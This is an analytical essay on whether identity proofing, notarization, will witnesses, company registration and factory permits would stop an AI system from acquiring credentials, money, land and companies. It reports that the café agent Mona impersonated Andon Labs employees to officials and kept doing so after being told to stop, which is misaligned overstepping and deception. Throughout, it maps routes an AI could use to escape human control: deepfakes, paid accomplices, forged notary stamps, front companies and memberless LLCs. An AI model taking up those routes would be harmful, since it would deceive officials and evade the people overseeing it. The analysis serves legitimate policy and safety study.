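European Union member states are due to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, an app that stores official credentials for reuse with agencies and companies. The initial identity check becomes more important because later uses of the wallet would depend on it. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the European standard for identity proofing has changed in response, and now has a baseline and an extended level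 and requires independent tests of defences against injected video. The method for those tests is also new. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a specialist at the testing laboratory iBeta recalled that organisations had noticed injection attacks before they took them seriously, and named a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as the turning point.

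### An AI with no identity of its own

Temoshok and colleagues use "person" to mean only a natural person, so an AI has no identity to prove. It can still use services that don't require identity proofing, and NIST allows providers to open accounts without it. To use other services, it would have to impersonate a real person, make up a fake one, or find a human to help.

Impersonation is possible at levels 1 and 2, but its success rate depends heavily on which product the provider bought. The software that Firc and colleagues tested copied a volunteer's movements onto another face, so each attack still had a human in front of a camera. A system that generated the whole applicant wouldn't need one, but their experiment didn't test how well that would work. An attacker who invents a person must also get past the comparison with official records. At level 3, impersonating a real person or inventing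 one requires a human impostor who will go to the site and leave a biometric sample.

Using a willing human is simpler than using a deepfake. The person's document, face and address are all genuine, so a better deepfake detector makes no difference. Remote workers from North Korea have similarly passed hiring checks with the help of people who appeared in their place. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports research by the vendor Socure in which offenders used genuine identities to evade traditional checks. Socure sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in finding that older methods fall short, but the argument does not depend on its data.

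NIST's list of threats includes a related case, in which a fake employer tricks a real applicant into completing the process. The suggested defences include agents trained to notice coercion or distress, a notice sent to the applicant's address and the option of proofing on site. These might protect a victim, but a willing participant won't look distressed, can throw the notice away and would only have to make one trip to meet level 3.

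The in-person check does tie the account to somebody the authorities can find. NIST has providers keep the level 3 biometric sample partly so that people can't later deny having enrolled. A paid accomplice who understands this may ask for more money or refuse, and one who doesn't may panic when the bank calls.

The AI would also depend on the accomplice's continued cooperation to keep control of the credential. Level 3 providers keep the biometric sample for account recovery too, so an accomplice who has handed over a phone and a PIN can return, show their face and take the account back. At lower levels, the accomplice can report the account as compromised, and the provider must suspend it.

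One such credential could still be very useful to an AI, since it might let the AI hold money, rent servers and pay people. But a bank has reason to ask questions if millions pass through the personal account of someone with a modest salary. To avoid that, the AI would need to spread its dealings across many people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement, or operate through a company, which in some countries means identity checks on the directors.

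## Signing before a witness or notary: deeds and wills

An accomplice with a verified account can sign most contracts from home, because American and European law stopped requiring ink signatures for them about 25 years ago. A few legal acts still need a witness or an official. Of these, deeds matter most for an AI that wants property or money. Wills are an example of how little a witness may have to check.

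### Most contracts no longer need ink

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, which Congress passed in 2000, bars anyone from refusing to enforce a contract or signature in interstate or foreign commerce solely because it is electronic. A typed name or a click on a button can count as a signature if the person meant it as one. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to adopt, contains much the same rule. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute.

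ESIGN leaves some documents out:

- wills, codicils (amendments to wills) and trusts that a will creates
- adoption, divorce and other family matters
- most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on cheques and secured loans among other things, though not its parts on selling and leasing goods
- court orders, notices and filings
- notices that cut off water, heat or power
- notices of default, foreclosure or eviction from a person's main home
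- notices that cancel health or life insurance
- product recalls that concern health or safety
- papers that must travel with dangerous materials

States remain free to allow electronic versions of these, and several now allow electronic wills.

Both laws also cover software that acts without a person reviewing each step, which they call an electronic agent. Under ESIGN, a contract made by such software is valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The model act adds that two programs can form a contract with each other even if no human knew about it at the time. So an AI that works for a person or company can buy servers or hire a contractor without human involvement. But if an AI acts for nobody, the contract would have no party on the AI's side.

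The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines three grades of electronic signature. A court can't reject even the simplest grade just for being electronic, but only the top grade, the qualified signature, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the Union. To get one, a person must enrol with an approved provider, either in person or by an accepted remote method. Under the regulation, each country still decides which acts need a particular form. In Germany, for example, an employer has to dismiss a worker on paper with a handwritten signature.

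### What a notary checks

A deed is the document that transfers ownership of land. ESIGN allows the deed and the notary's signature to be electronic, but it doesn't excuse the owner from appearing before the notary.

In an ordinary American notarization, the owner brings the deed and an identity document. The notary compares the photograph with the owner's face, asks whether the owner is signing willingly, and either watches the signing or hears the owner confirm an earlier signature. The notary then fills in, signs and stamps a certificate. Somebody takes the deed to a county office, which records it so that later buyers can see who owns the land. The notary doesn't check whether the signer owns the land or whether the price makes sense, and the clerk who records the deed usually sees only the paper.

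Normally only the seller signs a deed. The buyer doesn't have to meet the notary unless they have to sign a mortgage. Notarization therefore protects owners from losing land but does very little to screen buyers. An AI with money and a willing human or company could buy land without anyone on its side coming before a notary.

Remote online notarization replaces the meeting with a live video call. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2158* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, shows the usual steps:

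1. The signer and the notary connect by a system that lets them see and hear each other at the same time.
2. The notary establishes who the signer is. If the notary doesn't already know them, a witness whom the notary has identified can vouch for them under oath, or the notary can use at least two types of identity proofing, in which an outside service checks personal details against public or private records.
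3. The notary confirms that the document on the notary's side is the one the signer is signing.
4. The notary, or someone acting for them, records the session. The recording must survive for at least ten years.
5. The notary completes a certificate that discloses the use of video.

The notary also attaches an electronic signature and seal. NotaryLive (2026), which sells the service, says its notaries add a digital certificate that reveals later tampering with the file.

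Washington's new law also covers paper documents. The signer signs the document on camera, along with a declaration that it is the same document, and sends both to the notary within three days. The notary then certifies the document. A signer outside the United States may also use video, but only if the document has a connection to the United States, such as property there, and the country where the signer is doesn't forbid the signing.

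### How far remote notarization has spread

Virginia passed the first law allowing notarization by video in 2011, and it took effect in 2012. Montana, Texas and Nevada were among the next states to pass one. In 2020, when people couldn't safely meet, many governors issued temporary orders allowing some form of video notarization, and legislatures later made much of this permanent.

Published counts of the states that allow remote online notarization vary because sources count different things. *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), an article for the remote-notarization company Proof, gives 49 in its opening lines and 42 further down. NotaryLive cites the National Notary Association for a count of 49 states plus the District of Columbia. The American Land Title Association (ALTA), a trade body for companies that insure buyers against defects in ownership,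 reaches 48 by including emergency orders.

The best-supported count is 45 states with a law, 42 of them with the law in force. Motto lists the three whose laws aren't yet in effect (California, Massachusetts and North Carolina) and the five with none (Alabama, Connecticut, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina). ALTA's news archive described California in September 2023 as joining 44 other states, which gives the same total. A count of 49 would have to include Georgia, where a bill had passed both chambers in different forms but was still unsigned by July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026). Alabama is a borderline case because its notaries can identify a signer by video but must still sign the paper in ink.

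California's notaries will have to wait longest to offer remote notarization. The state enacted its law in 2023, but full implementation depends on a technology project due by January 2030. Californians can already use notaries in other states remotely. States generally recognise each other's notaries, so someone in Mississippi can sign before a notary in Virginia under Virginia's rules. Proof's on-demand notaries are commissioned in just five states and serve customers across the country. A remote signer therefore generally needs only one state to allow the practice, with some exceptions for land. Connecticut refuses remote notarization for local property closings even when the notary is elsewhere, and Georgia and South Carolina require lawyers to oversee closings, which limits the use of remote notarization there.

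A federal bill, the SECURE Notarization Act, would let every notary work remotely, set minimum standards, and require states and federal courts to recognise the results. The House of Representatives passed a version by voice vote in February 2023, but it never became law. Members introduced the bill again in the House in March 2025 and in the Senate that May. The Pennsylvania Association of Notaries listed no further action by July 2026, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

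Utah has gone furthest in treating video as presence. The Utah Legislature's *Remote notarization procedures* (2026), in the version in force since 6 May, provides that a lawful remote notarization satisfies any state law that requires a person to "personally appear before, or be in the presence of, a notary". This covers every such rule in Utah's statutes at once, whereas Japan's ministries went through theirs provision by provision. A separate Utah law from the same session lets counties accept digitally authenticated records instead of notarized ones, so some documents may no longer need a notary.

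Most people still close property deals in person. In an ALTA survey of 399 title professionals and businesses, fully digital and part-digital closings together made up 10% of transactions in 2022, up from 7% the year before. One provider, NotaryCam, reported more than 154,000 remote notarizations in 2024. Low demand may limit remote closings as much as the law does, since about 81% of borrowers in a 2022 survey said they preferred to close face to face.

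### Alabama's law against false sellers

The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), in force since 1 October, tightened the state's rules to stop people from selling land that belongs to somebody else. In a typical case described by the Alabama Securities Commission, which enforces the act, an impostor contacts an estate agent through a website and offers undeveloped land for sale. The two never meet, the sale closes electronically, and the real owner may not find out for a long time because nobody lives on the land.

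Senator Arthur Orr, the bill's sponsor, blamed a system built on "20th-century honesty and integrity", according to the Alabama Daily News' *Legislature close to final passage on title fraud prevention bill* (2026). Representative Paul Lee, who sponsored the House version, said some of the impostors don't live in the United States. The Senate passed the bill unanimously.

The Act's long title includes the phrase "to prohibit remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions", but no section contains such a ban. The only documents the Act bars from remote notarization are those connected with voting, and Limestone County's *Summary of Alabama Revised Notary Public Act* (2023) shows that this rule was already in place by then. The synopsis of the House version, the Alabama Legislature's *HB426* (2026), also described a ban on remote notarization of some property documents, so anyone who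 relies on the bill's descriptions will think Alabama restricted remote notarization more than it did.

The Act does change how remote notarization works. The notary provisions in the Alabama Legislature's *SB292* treat a signer in the room and a signer on video differently:

| | Signer in the room | Signer on video |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity, if the notary doesn't know the signer | One government photo ID | Two government IDs and a check against public or private records |
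| Where the signer must be | In Alabama | Anywhere in the United States |
| Recording | Not required | Required, and kept for seven years |
| Notary suspects the deal is illegal or false | May refuse | May refuse |
| Signer seems coerced or confused | May refuse | Must refuse |
| Signer's image appears artificially generated | Doesn't arise | Must refuse |

The rule on artificial images requires a notary to refuse once the notary "becomes aware" of the problem, even if that means losing the fee. It doesn't require the notary to run detection software or ask the signer to move, and even trained agents miss some fakes on video calls.

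The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* criticises the different rules for in-person and remote notaries when a signer seems coerced or confused. It argues that the state should either let all notaries decide or require all of them to refuse. That seems right, since a frightened signer is no safer for being in the same room as the notary. The table also shows that someone using a forged driving licence faces a weaker identity check in the notary's office than on a video call.

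These duties apply to Alabama's own notaries. Alabama generally recognises notarizations from other states, so a seller could still sign by video before a notary in Texas or Florida, who would follow their own state's rules.

Most of the Act concerns people other than notaries. An estate agent may take on an unknown seller without meeting them in person only if the seller provides government identification and ownership records. If no mortgage or similar loan is secured on the land, and it is vacant or its owner lives elsewhere, the firm handling the sale must check the seller's documents and identity before closing. This rule applies to a tax class that includes single-family homes, farmland and timberland. The firm must keep the evidence for five years. Advertising websites that deal directly with owners must also ask for identification and proof of ownership.

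The Act also makes a fraudulent sale easier to reverse. The Securities Commission can declare the sale void and impose a penalty of up to $100,000 per transaction, and courts must schedule a first hearing within 30 days after the complaint is served. Selling someone else's house is now a felony rather than a misdemeanour. The House bill as introduced would also have required notarization of every deed and photo identification from most people who present one for recording, but the Act includes neither rule.

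Other states are also adding checks, some of which require the signer to have a body. Arizona now requires notaries to take a thumbprint for property deeds, according to *Real estate deed theft is surging* (Randall, 2026) in the magazine InvestmentNews. The print doesn't identify an impostor on the spot, but it gives the police evidence that a forged licence doesn't. Virginia no longer lets notaries rely on knowing the signer personally to verify identity. Rhode Island now lets notaries refuse anyone who won't supply enough information for an identity check or pay for one.

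### What the fraud costs, and how impostors sign

Losses from real-estate fraud reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $173.6 million in 2024 to $275.1 million in 2025. The 2025 losses came from 12,368 complaints, an average of about $22,000 each. The category covers all real-estate fraud, and the low average suggests that many cases involved less money than the sale of a stolen plot of land. No source gives a separate figure for losses to impostors who sell land.

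Surveys of the title industry suggest that attempts at seller impersonation are becoming more common. In ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026), which surveyed 245 professionals, 59% of firms reported at least one attempt in the previous calendar year, compared with 28% in the 2024 survey. Firms that have seen the fraud may be more likely to answer, and ALTA's members sell insurance against it. But these biases probably affected the 2024 survey too, so they alone can't easily explain the doubling. According to Randall, half of the firms that had paid claims and knew the amounts put their average claim above $100,000.

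Once (2026), in *Deed fraud scheme spanning four states costs Texas man $1.5M*, reported that a Texan pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to sell vacant land in Massachusetts, Georgia, Indiana and Tennessee. The group used forged driving licences and passports in the real owners' names to convince the professionals involved, and the transactions came to more than $1.5 million. Once doesn't mention remote notarization. Charges against two alleged accomplices are pending.

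The best evidence on fraud methods comes from ALTA's 2024 survey, the *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study Report*, which covers both successful and failed attempts. Title professionals considered fake notary credentials the most common problem (43%), followed by the use of a real notary's credentials without consent (31%) and in-person notarization with a fake identity document (26%). It was rare for a criminal to pass a remote online notarization.

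In roughly three-quarters of cases, then, no honest notary saw the person who was supposedly signing. The impostor, or somebody helping them, put a false or stolen stamp on the document. A law requiring every signer to come to a notary's office would not stop these frauds, because the documents already appeared to meet that requirement. Only in the remaining quarter did somebody appear in person and deceive a real notary.

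This doesn't prove that remote notarization is safe. Few closings used it, so few frauds would have involved it even if it were no harder to fool. The survey also predates much of the recent improvement in fake video. Randall reports that nearly six in ten firms now describe manipulated voices and images as common in these schemes, but it is unclear whether the fakes fooled notaries or only estate agents on the telephone. The evidence does show that the fraud of recent years developed around paper documents.

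Industry advice is consistent with this. ALTA's member flyer, *Seller Impersonation Fraud in Real Estate*, recommends requiring a vetted remote online notary and lists a seller who "wants to use their own notary" as a warning sign. First American's *5 common fraud schemes and how title agents can avoid them* suggests either an in-person notarization or a vetted remote platform. In both remote options, the buyer's side picks a notary or platform it trusts. The Alabama House bill described a similar practice for sellers who close from a distance, in which the title agent would choose a notary near the owner and speak to that notary directly. This advice is sound because a presence requirement helps an absent buyer only if the buyer can confirm that the meeting took place.

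An AI that only communicates could commission a forged notary stamp as easily as any other fraudster, and then wouldn't need a stand-in to appear before a notary. But a forged deed doesn't transfer ownership, so the real owner can recover the land once they discover the sale. The fraud can produce money if the thief moves it quickly, but it can't give anyone secure possession of a site for a factory or data centre. To get a site, an AI would do better to buy openly from the real owner, and the notary would then check the owner's identity rather than the buyer's.

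### Two witnesses to a will

ESIGN excludes wills, and lawmakers have been slower to move them online than contracts or deeds. The person who made the will is dead when it takes effect and can't confirm what they meant, so courts have to rely on whatever evidence that person left.

In England and Wales, section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires a will to be in writing and signed by the person making it (the testator), or by somebody else in the testator's presence and at their direction. The testator must sign, or acknowledge the signature, while two witnesses are present together. Each witness must then sign, or acknowledge their own signature, in the testator's presence. Any gift to a witness, or to a witness's husband or wife, is void, but this does not invalidate the rest of the will.

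Courts long ago had to decide what presence means. In *Casson v Dade* (1781), decided under an earlier statute, a woman went to her attorney's office to make her will, found the room too hot and signed in her carriage outside. The witnesses watched her sign, then went back into the office to add their own signatures. The court upheld the will because she could have seen them sign through the window.

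In September 2020 the government extended that idea to video. An order under the Electronic Communications Act 2000 provided that presence included videoconference, and it applied to wills made from 31 January 2020 onwards. It didn't allow electronic signatures. The testator and both witnesses had to sign the same paper document, sent from one to the next, while the others watched live. If the testator died while it was still in the post, the will was not valid. The government renewed the order once and let it expire on 31 January 2024, so a will now needs two witnesses physically in sight of the testator again.

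The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales for the government, proposed a new Wills Act in May 2025. It would allow electronic wills, still with two witnesses, if they were made using a reliable system. The system would have to link the testator and witnesses to their signatures, distinguish the original from copies, and protect the original from unauthorised changes or destruction. Under a separate proposal, courts could give effect to a document that broke the formal rules if it clearly expressed the dead person's intentions. The government accepted then that the law was out of date, but it didn't commit to the proposals and stressed the need to protect elderly and vulnerable people from pressure. None of this takes effect until Parliament passes an act.

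American states have moved earlier, though unevenly. Under the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019, a will is valid if it is readable as text when the testator signs it electronically and two witnesses also sign. States can choose whether the witnesses may attend by live video, and whether a notary may take their place. The act relies on the witnesses rather than the kind of secure system the Law Commission wants, and lets a court uphold a defective will on clear and convincing evidence of what the testator intended. Utah adopted the act in 2020, and Colorado, North Dakota and Washington followed in 2021. Kentucky passed a law on electronic wills this April, and New York revised its own in February.

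The two approaches respond to different risks. A paper original is hard to alter without leaving marks, and the Law Commission wants software to provide the same protection. The American drafters were more concerned that a court might throw out a genuine will because someone had made it on a tablet. Witnesses don't have to do more under either approach than they did on paper. In England they needn't read the will or even know that it is a will, because their job is to confirm that this person signed it.

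### Whether a notary or witness would stop someone acting for an AI

Suppose an AI persuades a farmer to sell a field to a company it controls through a human director. The farmer shows a notary a real driving licence, truthfully tells the notary, when asked, that no one is forcing the sale, and can explain that the deed hands over the field for money. An Alabama notary would have no ground to refuse. People are free to take advice from lawyers, relatives and strangers, and the notary's questions do not distinguish an AI from any of them. Even if the farmer mentioned the AI, the notary would probably treat it like any other source of advice.

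If the farmer is frightened, can't explain the document, or keeps pausing to listen to an earpiece, the notary has grounds to refuse, and on a video call in Alabama would have to. A notary in the same room is more likely to notice the earpiece or a person waiting by the door, since the camera may not show either. This is the main advantage of physical presence over a well-run video check, and it works best against crude pressure. It helps less when an AI has won someone over during months of friendly conversation, because that person will arrive calm.

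An Alabama notary can refuse to notarize a document over video because of undue influence, meaning pressure or abuse of trust that overrides a person's own judgment, but this is very hard to detect in a ten-minute call. Courts usually examine it afterwards, using bank records, letters and witnesses who knew the person. The Law Commission has proposed letting courts infer undue influence in disputes over wills when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. That would help heirs who find that an AI spent a year winning their mother's trust, though it wouldn't prevent the signing. The AI's messages, if anyone kept them, might also be better evidence than heirs usually get.

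Refusal has another weakness, which is that the signer can go elsewhere. If each notary independently refuses a dubious request with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $k$ notaries accepts it is

$$1 - r^k$$

If nine notaries in ten would refuse, someone who asks ten of them still has about a 65% chance of finding one who agrees. Alabama's Act doesn't require notaries to tell anyone when they refuse, so the next one gets no warning. Asking ten notaries takes the signer time and risks one of them calling the police. The buyer's side can largely remove this weakness by choosing the notary, because then a single refusal ends the attempt.

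Some countries give the official much more to do. A German land sale needs a notary who is a trained lawyer, acts for neither side, reads the contract aloud and explains its consequences to the parties. A party can send an agent, but the notary must refuse if the deal plainly serves an unlawful purpose, and money-laundering rules require inquiries into who owns or controls a company that buys land. An AI acting through a front company would face harder questions there than in most American states. But a human would answer them, as with Timothy B. Lee's permit official, and the notary would have to judge whether that person knows the true purpose of the purchase and is telling the truth about it.

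## Forming a company: the human officer

An AI that wanted land, staff or a factory would almost certainly want a company too, because a company can own property, borrow and employ people in its own name. Timothy B. Lee assumes that somebody will eventually insist on meeting whoever runs it. The law requires a human at several points, but usually that person only has to be named. Sometimes they have to prove their identity, and they only occasionally have to appear in person.

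### Registering in Delaware, Britain and Estonia

Delaware, which has more registered companies than residents, requires very little to form one. The usual choice is a limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners from the company's debts and lets them write most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Under Delaware's LLC statute, somebody files a short certificate giving the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. The certificate doesn't list owners or managers, and the state doesn't check the identity of the person who signs it.

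The registered agent must be reachable in Delaware during ordinary hours, a weak presence requirement that commercial agents satisfy for thousands of companies at once. The company must also give its agent the name, address and telephone number of a human contact, who can be an employee or another person the company has appointed. That record stays with the agent. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have added a stronger check by making most small companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

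British law is stricter about who runs a company. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a human aged 16 or over, who needn't be British or live in Britain. The other directors may be companies. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted whatever names people filed. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and so have "persons with significant control", who include anyone holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Existing directors had a 12-month transition period, which has just ended. Anyone who ignores the rule risks criminal and civil penalties, according to Hill Dickinson's *Mandatory identity verification for directors, LLP members and PSCs* (2025).

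People can verify their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service, or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. Companies House says the process usually takes minutes and ends with a personal code. Directors abroad can use either route, according to Law Donut's *Company directors to provide identity verification from November* (2025). This is another case of enrolment, because a director verifies once and can use the same code for every company they join, and the law doesn't limit how many they can join. The rules will not apply to companies that serve as directors, or to people who file documents for others, until a later date, according to Taylor Wessing's *New identity verification requirements to start on 18 November 2025* (2025).

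The British check establishes that a director exists, but not who tells the director what to do. The Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who merely passed on an AI's orders would probably be breaking the law, but usually nobody looks into this unless the company fails or a shareholder sues. The act also defines a "shadow director" as a person whose directions the board is accustomed to follow, which excludes software because it isn't a person.

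Estonia's e-Residency programme, which began in 2014, gives foreigners a government-issued digital identity, but they must collect the smart card in person. It carries no right to live in Estonia. Applicants apply online, and the Estonian police run a background check. They then go to an embassy or another collection point, where staff check their passport, take their fingerprints and hand over the card. The card lasts five years, and replacing it requires a new application and another trip, although Estonia has been planning a phone-based version that would remove the need to collect anything. A cardholder can found a company online in an afternoon. Board members must be human, and a company whose board is abroad needs a local contact, which Estonian firms provide for a fee. Founders without a card can go through a notary.

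| | Delaware LLC | UK private company | Estonian company through e-Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human on paper | A contact, known to the registered agent | At least one director, and anyone with significant control | At least one board member |
| State checks identity | No | Yes, normally online | Yes, with a police background check |
| Someone must attend | The registered agent, for legal papers | Nobody, in most cases | The e-resident, once every five years |

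None of the three officials asks what the company will really do. Estonia's visit requires both the named person and an official to be present, and it ties the card to the person's fingerprints.

### The tax number, the bank and the lease

Most of the checks that Delaware omits come later. A company that wants to employ people or open a bank account needs a federal tax number, and since 2019 the Internal Revenue Service has required the applicant to name a "responsible party" who is a natural person. Under the Treasury's customer due diligence rule, the bank must also identify each individual who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. If no one owns 25%, the company must still name the manager.

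The human officer must prove their identity with official documents, but online banks rarely require a branch visit. Banks can set stricter requirements than the law does. Traditional Estonian banks often want a meeting and some real connection to the country, so many e-residents use payment companies instead.

A lease is a contract, so a human can sign it for the company electronically. The landlord's caution is usually a bigger obstacle than the law. A new company has no credit history, so a landlord may want a larger deposit or an individual who will guarantee the rent. A guarantor risks their own money and is therefore harder to recruit than someone who is a director in name only.

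Under English law, a lease longer than three years must be a deed. A company with one director signs a deed in front of a witness, and the Law Commission thinks the witness must be physically present. If two directors sign, the company needs no witness, so adding a second stand-in director removes the only presence requirement in the transaction.

### Bayern's company without members

At every step so far, some human could take the company away from the AI by firing it, emptying the account or selling the lease. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to do without the human owner in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It has four steps:

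1. One person forms an LLC and is its only member, meaning its only owner.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement.
3. The agreement provides that the company will act as a particular piece of software determines.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is still a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, and the agreement binds it to the software's decisions. The software acquires no rights, but in practice it controls an entity that has them.

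Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that about twenty states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Most of the act's provisions are defaults that an operating agreement can change, and the act lists the exceptions. The 90-day rule isn't listed, so Bayern concludes that the founder can override it in advance. Bayern suggests that if a court disagreed, two LLCs could each be the other's only member, so both would have a member without needing a human.

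Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislatures wrote these statutes assuming that an LLC has members, and that courts should read them that way. The text gives this some support, since the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, which is an odd way to govern a company that has none. But courts generally enforce LLC agreements as written, and Delaware law in particular requires them to give maximum effect to freedom of contract. No court appears to have decided the question. It is close for a single company with no members and, I'd guess, harder still for two companies that own each other, because that arrangement breaks no express rule.

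In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued that Bayern was broadly right about the law and found this alarming. A company run by an algorithm has no one to imprison, and if one state banned such companies, they could register in another state that wanted the registration fees.

Even if Bayern is right, the company needs a registered agent and must keep up its state filings and fees, or the state will dissolve it. It also needs a responsible party for the tax number and a manager to name to the bank. The scheme therefore removes the human owner but not the human officer. This helps an AI somewhat, because an officer is easier to replace than an owner and can't lawfully keep the assets. But the officer can still tell the bank about the arrangement, and compliance departments tend to ask about companies with no owners.

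Idaho (2022) and North Dakota (2023) excluded AI from legal personhood, and Utah (2024) barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws don't block Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the LLC. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, addresses such schemes more directly. Besides denying AI personhood, it would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would still allow a human manager to do whatever the software recommends.

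### Andon Labs' shop and café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has come closest to trying all this publicly. In its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, the company advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". It opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, in April 2026 with an agent named Luna in charge. Luna at first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

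*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a company that signed a three-year lease, gave Luna, an AI store manager, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist, and hired staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

Humans did the things that needed a legal person. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the lease (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). Petersson told Business Insider that the agent, Luna, had also had some difficulty with permits. The two full-time workers Luna picked are employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In an interview with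 Sherwood News, Luna said, "I own and operate Andon Market". The claim to operate the shop is fair, but the claim to own it is legally wrong, since the lease, the employment contracts and every purchase on the card bind Andon Labs.

The shop has done badly as a business. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that the New York Times found empty front windows, no signs outside and many candles. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September visit that found no customers and mounting losses. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and it made the recommendation only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop was still open on 2 December, according to KQED's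 *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), and a screen there listed the newer Claude Fable 5.2 as the model. The early mistakes may therefore not reflect how the shop runs today.

The company's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April under a Gemini-based agent named Mona, is the better test of how an AI deals with officials. Andon Labs again signed the lease. Swedish cafés must register before they open and can face sanctions if they don't, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Mona read the lease and listed tasks that included registering the food business and getting the landlord's approvals, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It hired two baristas. It also set up electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

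Sweden's business portal, verksamt.se, requires applicants to sign with an electronic identity that only registered residents can get, most commonly BankID, which banks issue. The police service that handles outdoor seating permits didn't ask for BankID, so Mona could apply on its own. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned it for revision. The second attempt succeeded. The police evidently judged the drawing and had no reason to ask about the applicant.

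Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. The company told it to stop, but it then did the same thing under another employee's name. Nothing suggests that the officials noticed, though a phone call to either employee would have exposed the impersonation.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the experiment takes up the time of police officers and suppliers who never agreed to take part. He wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would also be a sensible rule for anyone deploying such agents, but it only works if the operator is willing to follow it.

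Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is reasonably accurate for routine matters. The café even passed a Swedish labour inspection. But on the first day, Andon Labs supplied a tenant, an employer and a company with a good name, all willing. The experiments did not test how the businesses would fare if the human signatories were strangers who might back out, or if there were something to hide.

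### Getting permission for a factory

Opening a café requires paperwork, while a factory also requires inspections. For a big project, local authorities may well insist on seeing the chief executive, as Lee expected. But zoning law mostly regulates land use, and permission normally passes to the next owner. A planning board that refused an otherwise acceptable factory because its owner did not appear in person would therefore be open to legal challenge.

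In a typical American county, an industrial zone allows ordinary factories without a hearing. Elsewhere, or for heavier uses, the owner needs a conditional use permit, and the planning commission must notify the neighbours and hold a public hearing first. The owner can send a lawyer, engineer or consultant with written authority. The later stages let the applicant choose less and less of what the official sees:

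| Stage | Who appears for the applicant | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning hearing | A lawyer or consultant | The declared purpose, the traffic, who is paying |
| Air permit for a large polluter | Often nobody, but a senior officer must certify the application | Materials, processes, emissions |
| Building and fire inspections | The contractor or site manager | Whether the building matches the plans, and what it stores |
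| Workplace safety inspection | The site manager and the workers | What people actually do there |
| Federal licence to make explosives or firearms | Named "responsible persons", who supply fingerprints and photographs | Who controls the business, and their criminal records |

The hearing is the most public of these steps and perhaps the easiest to get through. Neighbours tend to ask about lorries and noise, and a good planning consultant will have drawings ready to answer questions. A consultant who believes the client makes battery casings will answer honestly. If a commissioner asks who owns the company, the consultant can name the director, and few commissions have the staff to look further.

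Officials sometimes check whether the people named in a file exist. When Westminster City Council reviewed the licence of Heaven, a London nightclub, it received many AI-generated objections. 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub* recounts that the licensing committee heard evidence on whether the objectors were real and their complaints true, then disregarded the objections. A local businessman pleaded guilty in April 2026 to making a false statement by generating two of the objection emails. It helped that the club had a strong reason to challenge the objections. An applicant for a factory permit faces the same scrutiny only if somebody opposes the project, so an unopposed project may get less.

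Inspections are harder to manage because the inspector looks at the building. Under federal workplace safety law, an employer who refuses entry can expect a warrant. The inspector can also question employees in private, so Lee's suspicious workers could share their concerns without having to contact the authorities first. The air permit also puts pressure on the officer, because whoever signs the certification must state, after reasonable inquiry, that the contents are true. A knowing lie is a crime, so a hired officer who has never asked what the plant makes risks prosecution by signing.

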